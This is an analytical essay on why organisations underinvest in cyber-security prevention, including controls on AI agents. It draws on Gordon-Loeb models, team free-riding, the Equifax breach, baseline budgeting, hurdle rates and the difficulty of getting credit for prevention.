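Newer data support the finding about the typical incident, though the amounts have grown. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by the US cyber security agency CISA, draws on the successor to Advisen's dataset. Adjusted for inflation, the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. As a share of the victim's revenue, it rose from 0.08% to 0.65%. A typical organisation's yearly chance of a significant incident rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. That is far below 97%, but the Institute counts only incidents that reached the public record, and big companies have many more of these than small ones.

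Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 claims that US insurers paid or expected to pay for incidents between 2019 and 2025. Half cost less than $83,000. Among firms with revenue above $25 million, even the worst 2.5% of claims came to no more than about 2% of revenue. These figures understate the full cost of the incidents because they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation. However, Verizon also left out incidents too small for the insurer to pay anything, which raises the median.

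Insurance further reduces the firm's own share of the loss. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) summarises an analysis of 5,500 claims by the insurance broker Willis, in which insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data-breach losses. Willis has an interest in showing that cover works. In the worked example, if insurance paid 90% of the $4.5 million and halving the chance still cost $100,000, the firm's best spending would drop from $561,000 to about $109,000. The calculation leaves out any extra premium for weak defences, although Romanosky recommended that insurers offer lower premiums to companies that improve their security.

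Direct costs may also understate owners' losses. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), a study of share prices after 176 incidents between 2022 and 2024, found lasting damage to shareholder value. It covers only incidents that affected at least 10,000 people, so its findings concern serious breaches at listed companies and are weak evidence about the median breach.

### The typical loss is the wrong number

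The case for spending little often rests on the median loss, but the best amount for the organisation itself depends on the mean, which is far higher. In the Cyentia Institute's data for 2015 to 2024, the median loss is $603,000 and the mean is $14 million, and the worst 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. Verizon left the mean out of its study so that it wouldn't be quoted without context, but said it would be seven figures, which is at least twelve times the $83,000 median.

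The difference can decide whether a firm should spend anything. If the chance of an incident is still 97% and spending $100,000 would halve it, a firm that expects an incident to cost $83,000 should spend nothing, while one that expects it to cost $1 million should spend about $211,000. A manager who has seen several cheap incidents and budgets for another may spend well below the firm's private optimum without noticing.

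Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model, because nobody treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to paying its average cost. Even for smaller losses, *L* includes only what the firm loses, so a small budget that makes sense for the firm may not make sense for its customers.

### When nobody knows whether the controls work

The result of the worked example depended on *a*, which firms rarely know. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes any real control. A firm can defend a budget of either zero or $1.1 million for the same risk by choosing a different value of *a*, and an executive who wants to save money has a reason to choose the pessimistic one.

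Underestimating the controls is the more expensive mistake, though. Suppose the firm believes that halving the chance costs $10 million and so spends nothing, when it really costs $100,000. Its expected bill is $4.365 million, against $1.22 million if it had spent $561,000, a difference of over $3.1 million. If it instead spends $561,000 on controls that hardly work, it is only about $330,000 worse off. If those are the only two possibilities, spending the $561,000 is better than spending nothing as long as the firm sees more than about a one in ten chance that the controls are good. It could do better still by testing them on a small part of its systems before paying for the rest.

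## Risks that no one department owns

The Gordon-Loeb model treats a firm as one decision-maker with one budget. Real companies divide both their budgets and their losses among departments, so a control can be worth buying for the company as a whole but not for any single department.

Suppose a control costs $100,000 a year and would save the company $300,000 a year. Four departments would share the saving equally, so each would gain $75,000. A department that bought the control from its own budget would lose $25,000 a year, so none of them buys it, even if all four have estimated the risk correctly. The company misses a net gain of $200,000 a year.

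If four departments share a loss equally, one of them will pay for a control on its own only if the control saves the company more than four times what it costs. Unequal shares of the loss can help. If one department bore 40% of the loss, it would gain 120, so it would buy the control alone and protect the other three for free.

The departments could also split the bill, at 25 each. This can work for a control with a fixed price, because a department that refused to pay would block the purchase and lose 75 to save 25. But security spending can usually be a little larger or smaller, and a department that trims its contribution keeps all the money it saves while bearing only a quarter of the added risk. The earlier firm, with $4.5 million at stake, could halve its chance of a breach for $100,000 and did best to spend $561,000. If four departments shared the loss equally and each chose its own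 contribution, they would spend only about $230,000 in total. With 44 equal departments, nobody would contribute anything.

### Teams and many hands

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of free riding in general terms in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose members each choose how much effort to make. Border explains in a set of lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, that the members' pay can depend only on the team's total output, because nobody can observe anything else, and that their shares must add up to that output. A member has the right incentive only if he gains a full dollar whenever his effort earns the team an extra dollar. Two members can't both gain that dollar, so somebody makes too little effort.

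Holmstrom's solution is to have a principal, someone above the team, run a scheme in which the members' payments don't add up to the team's actual gain or loss. In the example, head office could charge every department for the whole of any loss instead of a quarter of it. Each department would then compare an average charge of 300 a year with the control's cost of 100, and would want the control. Without the control, head office would collect an average of 1,200 a year from the four departments for a loss of 300.

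Such a scheme is harsh on department heads, who could lose a year's budget because of a colleague's mistake. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, noted that Holmstrom's result doesn't generally hold when team members dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member after a bad result, but few companies would want to try it.

But a company already has a principal, the chief executive, who can buy the control centrally or order each department to pay 25. Divided budgets therefore explain underfunding only if the people at the top also miss the combined saving or don't act on it.

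Dividing a risk among departments also makes it hard to say who was responsible after a loss. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he added that people in this position are also less likely to see their own part in the harm. A manager who expects colleagues to share the blame for a breach has less reason to spend his own budget on preventing it.

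Thompson doesn't think blaming the organisation as a whole solves the problem. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals and blaming a "failure of imagination" instead, which gave reformers little idea of which jobs to redesign. He wants investigators to identify who did what, and the organisation then to appoint overseers who must answer for its structure in future. He concedes that this would add to the number of people involved.

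### Who owns the risk from AI agents

Arkose Labs asked 300 respondents who owned AI-agent risk day to day at their organisations. The security team owned it at 44.7% of organisations, several teams shared it at 34.7%, and the chief information officer or AI leadership owned it at 20.3%. Only one respondent (0.3%) named a business unit. Yet according to Arkose Labs, agent projects often start in engineering and product teams, and security joins later. The units that deploy agents therefore almost never own the risk. However, all the respondents came from security, fraud, identity or AI functions, so none represented those units.

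This separation can lead a company to use too many agents as well as to protect them too little. Suppose a sales department's agent earns it 200 a year and creates an expected loss of 300, of which sales bears a quarter. Sales gains 125 by using the agent, while the company loses 100. If head office charged sales for the whole loss, sales would drop the agent. If a control costing 100 could remove the risk, sales would instead keep the agent, buy the control and still gain 100.

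Head office would first have to know that the agent caused the loss, but only 26% of respondents were very confident that they could prove an AI agent's involvement in an incident. For the rest, AI-agent risk may resemble Holmstrom's case, in which people can see the result but cannot trace it to a contributor.

Seventy-six percent said that their top executives were not deeply involved or did not understand the risk well. This matters for the same reason, because those executives are the principal, the only people in a position to add up the four savings of 75. But the figure combines two complaints with different remedies. A briefing might help an executive who doesn't understand the risk, but it would do little for one who understands it and leaves it to others.

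None of this shows that divided ownership lowers spending. Arkose Labs published the 6% average for its whole sample and did not compare companies that share ownership with those that don't. About 65% of respondents named a single owner, and the average was still only 6%. Even if companies that share ownership spend less, this might be because they have few agents, and so have little to protect and no reason to appoint an owner.

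Sharing responsibility may also help. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026) praises organisations in which departments share responsibility for cyber security instead of leaving it to one team. This fits the free-rider argument if the departments share the work, such as installing updates and checking who has access, while one person decides what to buy and has the budget for it. The Arkose Labs answer "shared responsibility" could describe this arrangement or one in which departments also share the buying decision.

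### Where the Equifax patch fell

In 2017 attackers broke into Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, through a publicly known flaw in the free software package Apache Struts. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) describes a 14-month investigation in which the committee's Republican staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and judged the breach entirely preventable. *The Equifax breach report* (2018), a critical post on the blog Surfing Complexity, reproduces the testimony about who should have fixed the flaw.

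The flaw became public on 7 March, and the US government's cyber-emergency team alerted Equifax the next day. The vulnerable system, ACIS, dated from the 1970s and included the website where consumers disputed their credit records. Equifax's patching policy assigned duties to a "business owner", a "system owner" and an "application owner". The committee asked Graeme Payne, formerly a senior vice president and chief information officer for the company's corporate platforms, who held these roles for ACIS.

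| Step | Who should have done it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the flaw | Threat and vulnerability team | It emailed an internal list on 9 March, asking for a patch within 48 hours |
| Act on the email | Application owner | Equifax had designated nobody; Payne guessed at two IT employees |
| Install the patch | System owner | Equifax had designated nobody; Payne guessed at someone in the infrastructure group |
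| Find systems without the patch | An automated scan | The scan ran in a directory that missed ACIS |

The patch was still missing weeks later, when the attackers got in. Equifax then fired Payne, ostensibly for not forwarding the email, but firing him did not settle who owned ACIS. He told the committee that it made no sense to expect a senior vice president to pass every alert to people three or four layers below him.

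The Equifax case is strong evidence that work nobody owns doesn't get done, but weaker evidence about funding. The patch was cheap. Equifax had paid for a team to send the warning and for software to look for the flaw, but neither alerted the people who could have installed the patch. An internal audit in 2015 had found that the company patched its systems late. The committee also faulted Equifax for having no clear lines of authority, and the company's security chief and chief information officer reported through separate chains.

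The replacement of ACIS comes closer to a funding decision. Equifax was already moving off the old system when the attackers struck. Payne testified that security was probably one reason for the move, but that the main one was how hard the system was to maintain. This fits the free-rider argument, because the technology managers paid for the project mainly for its benefit to them, and the protection of consumers' data was a side benefit that came too late.

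The committee's staff interviewed only three former employees at length, and apparently none of the people Payne named, so it isn't clear how the people he named understood their duties. Surfing Complexity objects that the staff judged Equifax with hindsight and never established whether ACIS was a special case. Many companies probably have systems with equally vague ownership, and Congress doesn't investigate the companies that happen to patch them in time.

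### What security chiefs say limits them

If divided ownership leaves prevention underfunded, we would expect the people in charge of security to complain mostly about money. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers, about how they obtained their budgets. IBM sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants.

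Outside government, finding skilled staff was a harder problem than getting money. One chief had three jobs open for months, and another lost a candidate to an offer $30,000 higher. Some 88% of participants said their budgets had grown, and none reported a cut. One, whose budget had nearly doubled, said he had never seen a request refused. About 40% had met some resistance from senior managers, but often because the managers doubted that the security team could carry out so many projects at once.

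The security chiefs won money mainly by making the company's risks visible to the people above them. Many used frameworks, which are structured lists of risks and controls that show an executive where the company is weak and what it would cost to improve. Pointing to legal requirements was the most reliable way to get a project approved, but three of the four who said their senior managers didn't support them also relied mainly on that argument. One official described a colleague who graded each division on 20 measures, such as how fast it installed patches, and watched the divisions compete for better grades. The grades made each division's contribution visible, which removes the cause of free riding in Holmstrom's model.

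For private companies, these interviews are evidence against divided ownership as a general explanation of low spending. But almost all the companies already had a security chief, the usual remedy for divided ownership, and there was no comparison group without one. Many participants attributed their managers' support to recent breaches in the news, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. Slightly more than half still thought their own organisation spent too little.

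That generosity may not have lasted. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that limited resources were still a barrier, along with talent shortages and cultural resistance.

The ownership explanation fits government much better. Moore and colleagues interviewed six officials at length about government's particular problems. The security chief of a US federal department has authority over its agencies but little control of their budgets. One federal security chief said of these officers, "They don't have money, they don't have people". A state official was responsible for securing systems that the counties chose and paid for. Six interviews are a small sample, and because money was tight throughout government, these officials might have been short of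 it under any arrangement.

### Do rules on responsibility raise spending?

The obvious remedy is to make one executive responsible for the risk. Li and Schnedler (2024) argue in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* that declaring a single person responsible can solve a free-rider problem. The federal officials' experience suggests that the person also needs a budget, or the power to stop a deployment, because otherwise they could be fired for a failure they had no means to prevent.

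A risk owner with enough power can spend too much on prevention. Suppose the control that costs 100 and saves 300 would also delay a product and lose 250 in sales. The company should turn it down, but an executive who answers only for security would buy it. This is a reason to charge the deploying unit for the security loss, since that unit would also weigh the delay.

Governments have tried to assign responsibility by law. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022 for sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires an organisation's management body to approve its cyber-security measures, oversee them and take training. Countries must also make it possible to hold the body's members liable when the organisation breaks these rules. That puts the duty on the people who can see the total saving, though it is less certain that they can carry it out well. Most of the experts interviewed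 for *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cyber security, said that boards without expertise often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?" Some boards relied on their security chief to teach them how to supervise the chief's own work.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, is closer to Thompson's overseers. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a violation in their area. At Equifax, such a statement might at least have named an executive answerable for ACIS, though it probably wouldn't have named the person who should have installed the patch.

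The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, took a lighter approach in 2023. It required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, and to describe each year how their board and management handled cyber risk. A company could comply by describing a committee, even if nobody on it had the final say.

There is little evidence that any of this raises spending. Hi-Network's *Cybersecurity managers with a direct line to executive boards set the tone* (2022) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's sent a survey to about 5,000 organisations and linked a security manager's direct line to the board with investment in security. But a board that already cares about security is more likely both to fund it and to want to hear from the person in charge, so the direct line itself may not have raised spending.

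The two European regimes would allow a better test because each took effect at different times for different firms. Many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, and the UK extended its regime to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019. Researchers could compare the security budgets of similar firms just before and after the rules began to apply to some of them but not others. They would also need to see what firms spent any extra money on. One federal security chief told Moore and colleagues that the yearly audit of his several hundred systems ran from January to November, and that by late January the inspectors were asking about the previous year's weaknesses.

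## How budgets carry last year's priorities forward

Even when a risk has a clear owner, the owner still has to secure money for it in the yearly budget. Most organisations set each year's budget by adjusting the previous year's, a practice called baseline budgeting, which favours risks that already have a budget line.

### A new risk in a budget round

A hypothetical company has a $10 million security budget. The finance department sends the security chief last year's figure for each budget line and allows 4% growth overall, the average that IANS reported for 2025. Pay rises and more expensive contracts use up $300,000 of the $400,000 increase. The chief wanted $1 million to control the company's AI agents, but the managers of four existing budget lines also want part of the remaining $100,000. The chief splits it equally five ways because that causes the fewest arguments, so AI agents get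 $20,000.

The four managers had to justify only their increases, while whoever spoke for AI agents had to justify every dollar, with few past incidents and no past spending as support. The next year's agent budget starts from $20,000, and at 4% growth a year it would take about a century to reach $1 million. This can happen even if everyone involved believes that agents are the company's largest risk, and without anyone deciding that $20,000 is the right amount to spend on prevention.

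The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described a similar process in the US federal government in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). Officials and members of Congress rarely reviewed an agency's whole budget. They treated most of its existing funding as its base, and argued over small changes and whether it was getting its fair share. Wildavsky thought this was a reasonable way to handle a budget too large for anyone to examine in full.

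Companies also use other criteria to divide funds, but these don't much help prevention of a new risk either. In the executive survey behind *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority Within Firms*, most companies said they divided funds according to the value of each project, the reputation of the divisional manager, the timing of the cash flows and senior managers' "gut feel". Work to prevent a new risk often has no manager with a reputation behind it, and its savings arrive slowly.

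### How much allocations really move

Most evidence on budget inertia concerns business units, not risks. In an article for the consulting firm McKinsey, *How to put your money where your strategy is*, Hall, Lovallo and Musters (2012) examined 1,616 US-listed companies that each operated in at least two industries between 1990 and 2005. The correlation between business units' capital spending in one year and the next averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean the pattern didn't change. For a third of the units it was 0.99.

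High correlations between one year's budget and the next can hide large changes in small items. Suppose a company divides its security budget among five risks in shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the next year changes them to 45%, 18%, 13%, 9% and 15%. The smallest risk's share has tripled, but the correlation between the two years' shares is still 0.96 because the largest share dominates the calculation. Some persistence is also sensible, since a unit that runs mines will need more capital every year than one that sells software.

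Hall and colleagues tested the effect of last year's figure in a business game in which groups of senior executives divided a fictitious company's capital among its businesses. All the executives received the same forecasts of growth and returns, but only half saw the previous year's allocation. Those who saw it stayed much closer to it, though it had little to do with future returns, while the others followed the forecasts. Hall and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to rely on whatever number is at hand. They add that in real companies, a division head who gets less than last year looks weak.

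In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found from company records that firms lean towards giving each business unit the same amount of capital. They then ran two experiments in which experienced managers divided capital among the divisions of a hypothetical firm. The managers had no divisions of their own to defend, but their allocations still varied with how the firm was divided up.

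If security budgets work the same way, how they are divided into headings affects how much money a risk receives. Suppose a security chief splits $10 million equally among four headings, and securing AI agents is one of five equal items under identity management. That item gets $500,000. If the chief gives it its own heading, making five in all, it gets $2 million, although the risk is the same.

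*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of 115 finance chiefs at diversified European companies, many of whom acknowledged that their firms often spread capital more evenly than financial criteria suggest. They said this was mainly because people inside and outside the company treat an allocation as a signal, so cutting a division's budget can do damage beyond the lost money.

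Some of what looks like bias may be good judgement. An earlier study found that companies with several divisions allocated capital efficiently among only 25% of their business segments. *Three Essays on Strategic Capital Allocation* (Vieregger, 2013) reproduced that result, but the figure rose to 53% under a measure that counted future growth as well as current profit. Lovallo co-wrote both the McKinsey article and the Bardolet study, so the two are not fully independent.

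### Hurdle rates

Even when managers consider a new risk, spending to prevent it may still fail the company's financial test. Many firms set a hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return a project must be expected to earn before they will fund it. They discount future savings at this rate, so a higher rate makes those savings worth less today. For example, $1 million saved ten years from now is worth about $558,000 today at 6% a year, and about $247,000 at 15%.

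Consider a control that costs $6 million now and avoids $1 million of expected loss a year for ten years. At a 6% rate the savings are worth $7.4 million today, so the control gains $1.4 million. At 15% they are worth $5.0 million, so it loses $1.0 million. A sales project that also costs $6 million but brings in $4 million a year for two years fares much better at high rates:

| Yearly rate | Control | Sales project |
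|---|---|---|
| 6% | Gains $1.4 million | Gains $1.3 million |
| 8.4% | Gains $0.6 million | Gains $1.1 million |
| 11.5% | Loses $0.2 million | Gains $0.8 million |
| 15% | Loses $1.0 million | Gains $0.5 million |

The middle two rates come from *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), for which a team read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. Firms put their cost of capital, the return that their lenders and shareholders require, at 8.4% on average. Their hurdle rates averaged 15.7%, but many firms leave head-office costs out of their project estimates and raise the hurdle to compensate. Among firms that Gormsen and Huber were sure had counted all those costs, the average hurdle was 11.5%.

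A fair comparison therefore gives a gap of about three percentage points, not seven. That gap is still enough to reject this control, which breaks even at about 10.6%. If a company includes the cost of running the control in the $6 million and then applies the 15.7% rate, it counts some overhead twice.

Most firms also use a single discount rate, based on their typical project. Finance textbooks recommend a different rate for projects that are more or less risky than the rest of the business. If break-ins are as likely in a recession as in a boom, the savings from preventing them don't rise and fall with the company's sales, which is a reason to use a lower rate for prevention.

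The finance chiefs in Hoang and colleagues' survey gave another reason for high hurdles. Division managers exaggerate the returns on their projects to attract money, so head office raises the hurdle to correct for this. A security chief who estimates the expected loss honestly then has to clear a hurdle that was raised because other managers exaggerate.

Hurdle rates change slowly even when firms know that their cost of capital has changed. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) report that most firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year but change their hurdle rate less than once in five years. At US firms, the average gap between the hurdle rate and the estimated cost of capital grew from three percentage points in 2002 to five in 2020, partly because firms held their hurdle rates steady while capital became cheaper. Something similar could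 happen with a technology risk if a company updates its estimate of the risk each year but not the rule it uses to set spending based on that estimate.

Hurdle rates matter most for large projects with slow returns, such as replacing Equifax's old ACIS system. They hardly affect decisions about yearly subscriptions. For example, a company that pays $1 million in January to avoid $1.2 million in losses by December earns a 20% return, which clears a 15% hurdle.

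### When money is tight

Prevention is easy to cut because the harm comes later and may not come at all. Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so this is hard to observe in security. It is easier to study in workplace safety because US workplaces have to record injuries.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched injury records for 2002 to 2011 with company accounts, using 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms. About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, against one in 27 at other firms. With other differences controlled for, the first group's injury rate was still 5% to 15% higher. These firms had more injuries than both firms that missed their forecasts and firms that beat them comfortably, so poor performance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

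The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. In a summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel add that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's compensation costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers apparently protect safety better when they can see how neglecting it will hurt the firm.

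*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more on calls with investors. Pressure to hit a particular target may harm safety, even though scrutiny from analysts seems to improve it.

Debt has a similar effect to a looming profit target. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 43,721 yearly records from workplaces at 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22% of its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt.

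Cohn and Wardlaw cautioned that this was not strong evidence that debt causes injuries, so they also looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the credit freeze of 2007 and 2008, and swings in the oil price, which altered the cash available to oil companies' other businesses. Injuries generally moved in the opposite direction to cash, and a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered the injury rate by an estimated 8% to 12%. The oil test involved only 19 companies, but the three events affected largely different firms, so any other cause would have had to produce the same pattern each time. Pressure from lenders may have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the pressure lenders put on firms that break the terms of a loan makes workplaces less safe.

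More money doesn't always bring more prevention, though. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that when metal prices rose, US metal mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules, because the output lost to time spent on safety was then worth more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of additional output. A company rushing to deploy AI agents because they are profitable may have the same incentive to neglect safety as a mine during a price boom.

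These studies measure injuries, not spending, and a firm short of cash may be right to postpone a safety control. But they show that managers can spend less on preventing a danger without changing their minds about it. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firm value was 6.1% lower for each standard-deviation increase in injuries. If the injuries caused that difference, the cuts in safety spending also hurt owners.

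### Inertia or disbelief

A small budget for preventing risks from AI agents could mean that a company is slow to act on its beliefs, or that its executives don't hold the beliefs they report. These explanations look the same in any single year, but over several years spending should catch up with the reported beliefs only if the company was just slow to act.

Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on a risk, and new information raises the amount it should spend by its own estimates to $1 million. If it closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year, its spending will follow the rule *s*′ = *s* + 0.25 × (*T* − *s*), where *s* is this year's spending, *s*′ is next year's and *T* is the $1 million target. A company that doesn't believe the new information will only add 4% a year:

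| Years later | Slow company | Disbelieving company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $208,000 |
| 3 | $663,000 | $225,000 |
| 5 | $810,000 | $243,000 |

Over the five years, the slow company still spends about $1.8 million less on prevention than its own beliefs about the risk justify. That shortfall could be serious if the risk is greatest early on.

The pace at which spending rises can also help explain why a company underspent. Spending should stay low and then rise sharply if the company was waiting to learn which control to buy, but rise gradually if its budgets follow fixed habits. Spending can also jump after a disaster, for reasons that have more to do with who gets credit for prevention.

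Prevention spending may catch up over time because of budget inertia or because sceptical executives are persuaded along the way. A yearly survey of the same companies could distinguish these explanations. Inertia would be the better explanation if a company's loss estimates were high from the beginning and spending rose gradually towards the level they implied, while disbelief would be the better one if the estimates rose only when spending did.

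### What security chiefs planned in 2026

No such data exist for AI agents yet, and surveys of planned budgets are the nearest substitute. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports a survey of 302 security chiefs that the consulting firm ran in March 2026 with GLG, a company that connects clients with experts. In every named product category, from cloud security to firewalls, at most 10% of the chiefs expected to spend less than in 2025. Cuts were most common for firewalls, but even there three times as many chiefs planned an increase as planned a cut.

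Baseline budgeting would produce this pattern, because it adds new items and leaves old ones alone. But the older threats haven't gone away, so the chiefs may have had good reason not to cut spending on them. If they won't cut, funding for a new risk can grow only as fast as the total budget allows.

Organisations show some signs of catching up. BCG asked 70 practitioners which measures they were using to secure AI systems and agents. Only 17% were using limits on agents' actions, but about a third were piloting them. Repeating the question in 2027 would show whether the pilots became permanent or remained a cheap way of appearing to act. Of the chiefs, 49% expected the use of AI to raise security spending for one or two years, after which growth would return to normal. That could give a slow company enough time to buy the controls it wants, or the new budget line could become another fixed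 base.

In EY's survey, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026, 85% of the security leaders who used AI in their own work said their budgets were too small for AI-enabled threats. Respondents expected spending on AI defence tools to rise sharply, which would be far faster than baseline budgeting normally allows. But that rise would not show that companies were catching up on the risk from their own AI agents.

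Plans can also differ from actual spending. A security chief's plan is partly a request that the finance department may refuse. Spending can exceed plans too, since BCG says that spending on cyber security has been outpacing projections.

### The case for stable budgets

Reopening every budget line each year has drawbacks. The finance chiefs whom Hoang and colleagues surveyed said that divisions' wasteful efforts to attract more capital were a common problem. If every figure were negotiable, managers would spend more time lobbying, and money might go to the best lobbyist instead of the largest risk. On the calls that Gormsen and Huber read, many managers made a similar argument for stable hurdle rates, which they said stop executives from expanding their divisions just to make them bigger.

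Stable budgets also protect prevention from shifts in attention. A company that rebuilt its budget around the latest headline could take money from installing updates, which prevents ordinary break-ins, and spend it on defending against an attack that never happens. Once a risk has its own budget line, baseline budgeting can keep funding its prevention through quiet years, when nobody would think to request the money. Baseline budgeting therefore probably preserves spending on backups, even though it also holds back spending on AI agents.

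Moving money is also slow to pay off. Among the companies Hall and colleagues studied, the third that moved the most capital between units returned 10.2% a year to shareholders, against 7.8% for the third that moved the least. But over periods shorter than three years, the companies that moved more did worse. *Resource re-allocation capabilities in internal capital markets*, which covers several thousand firms over 18 years, also links more movement with better performance, except in the most extreme cases. Neither result proves that moving money improved performance, because companies with good new opportunities have both more reason to move money and better prospects.

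### Reopening the budget on purpose

A ring-fenced fund, which managers can spend only on a stated purpose, lets an organisation start funding a new risk without renegotiating the rest of its budget. Hall and colleagues describe a natural-resources company that let its chief executive allocate 5% of its capital outside the normal process, though they don't report how well the fund did. For the company with the $10 million security budget, the same share would be $500,000, or 25 times what it gave AI agents in the ordinary round. But the fund's size could become a new baseline that nobody revisits when the risk grows.

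Other companies require managers to defend some of what they already have. As chief executive of Exxon Mobil, Lee Raymond had planners name 3% to 5% of the company's assets each year for possible sale, and a division could keep a listed asset only by presenting a convincing plan to turn it around. According to Hall and colleagues, this sped up the replacement of weak assets. A security chief could review old controls this way, though a control that has stopped every attack may look as useless as one that was never tested by one.

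Zero-based budgeting goes further and requires managers to justify the whole budget from nothing. It takes a lot of work, and a manager can still write a new justification for last year's figure. The results of Hall and colleagues' game suggest a version that takes less work. The finance chief could ask two people to propose a split of the security budget from the same estimates of risk, and show last year's figures to only one of them. The difference between their proposals for AI agents would be a rough measure of how much the old budget was holding down the new one.

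## Pandemic preparedness and the lack of credit for prevention

A finance chief who reopens the security budget will ask what last year's prevention achieved. If the controls worked, nothing happened, and the security chief can't prove that anything would have happened without them.

A year without an incident is weak evidence that prevention works, and it is weaker still when incidents are rare. Suppose a company faces a 10% yearly chance of an incident, and a control that works would cut it to 1%. The chance of a year without an incident is 99% if the control works and 90% if it is useless, so each such year multiplies the odds that it works by only 1.1. A finance chief who started at even odds would need 32 consecutive years without an incident to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the yearly chance were 2% and prevention halved it, this would take about 295 years. A single incident at the first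 company would be much stronger evidence, cutting the odds that the control works tenfold and cancelling the effect of about 24 years without one.

Managers who fund prevention earn credit slowly and can lose it suddenly, while everyone can see the people who clean up after an incident. A leader who cares about credit may therefore spend too little on prevention even after estimating the risk correctly.

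### How cutting maintenance looks like a gain

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. The two management researchers studied more than a dozen organisations over a decade and represented their findings as feedback loops. In their model, a factory's output depends on the hours people work and on its capability, meaning how much each hour produces. Time spent on training, maintenance and fixing the causes of defects raises capability after a delay, and capability decays without that time.

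When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work longer hours, which Repenning and Sterman call the Work Harder loop. This closes the gap at once, but only for as long as the overtime lasts. In the Work Smarter loop, managers invest in capability instead. The gain lasts longer, but it can take months or years to arrive, and some of the investments fail.

People have only so many hours, so time spent keeping up with current work leaves less for improvement. This creates the Reinvestment loop. A factory that is doing well has time for improvement, so it does better still. In a factory that is behind, people drop improvement to keep up, so capability decays and the factory falls further behind.

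The Shortcuts loop explains why so many organisations neglect maintenance. An hour taken from maintenance adds to production immediately, while the machines take months to wear out. Repenning and Sterman call the time in between a "grace period", when output is higher and maintenance costs are lower.

Suppose a workshop has 400 hours of staff time a month and makes 10 units an hour. It spends 100 hours on maintenance, which is just enough to keep capability steady. A new manager stops all maintenance, and capability then falls by 5% a month:

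| Month | Output with maintenance | Output without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 3,095 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 2,940 |
| 12 | 3,000 | 2,275 |
| Whole year | 36,000 | 36,771 |

The manager beats the previous year's total by 2% and may be promoted for it. The successor inherits a workshop that makes 5.4 units an hour. Restarting maintenance takes 100 hours out of production, so output drops again, to about 1,620 units, before it can recover. Anyone who compares the two managers by their results will credit the one who stopped maintenance instead of the one who restarted it.

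Managers also draw the wrong lesson from the grace period. In an example from the paper, managers press staff for the equivalent of six more hours of work a week each. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and quietly take the other four from training and maintenance. The managers see a gain of six hours, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold and conclude that staff had been slacking. Over the years, companies promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

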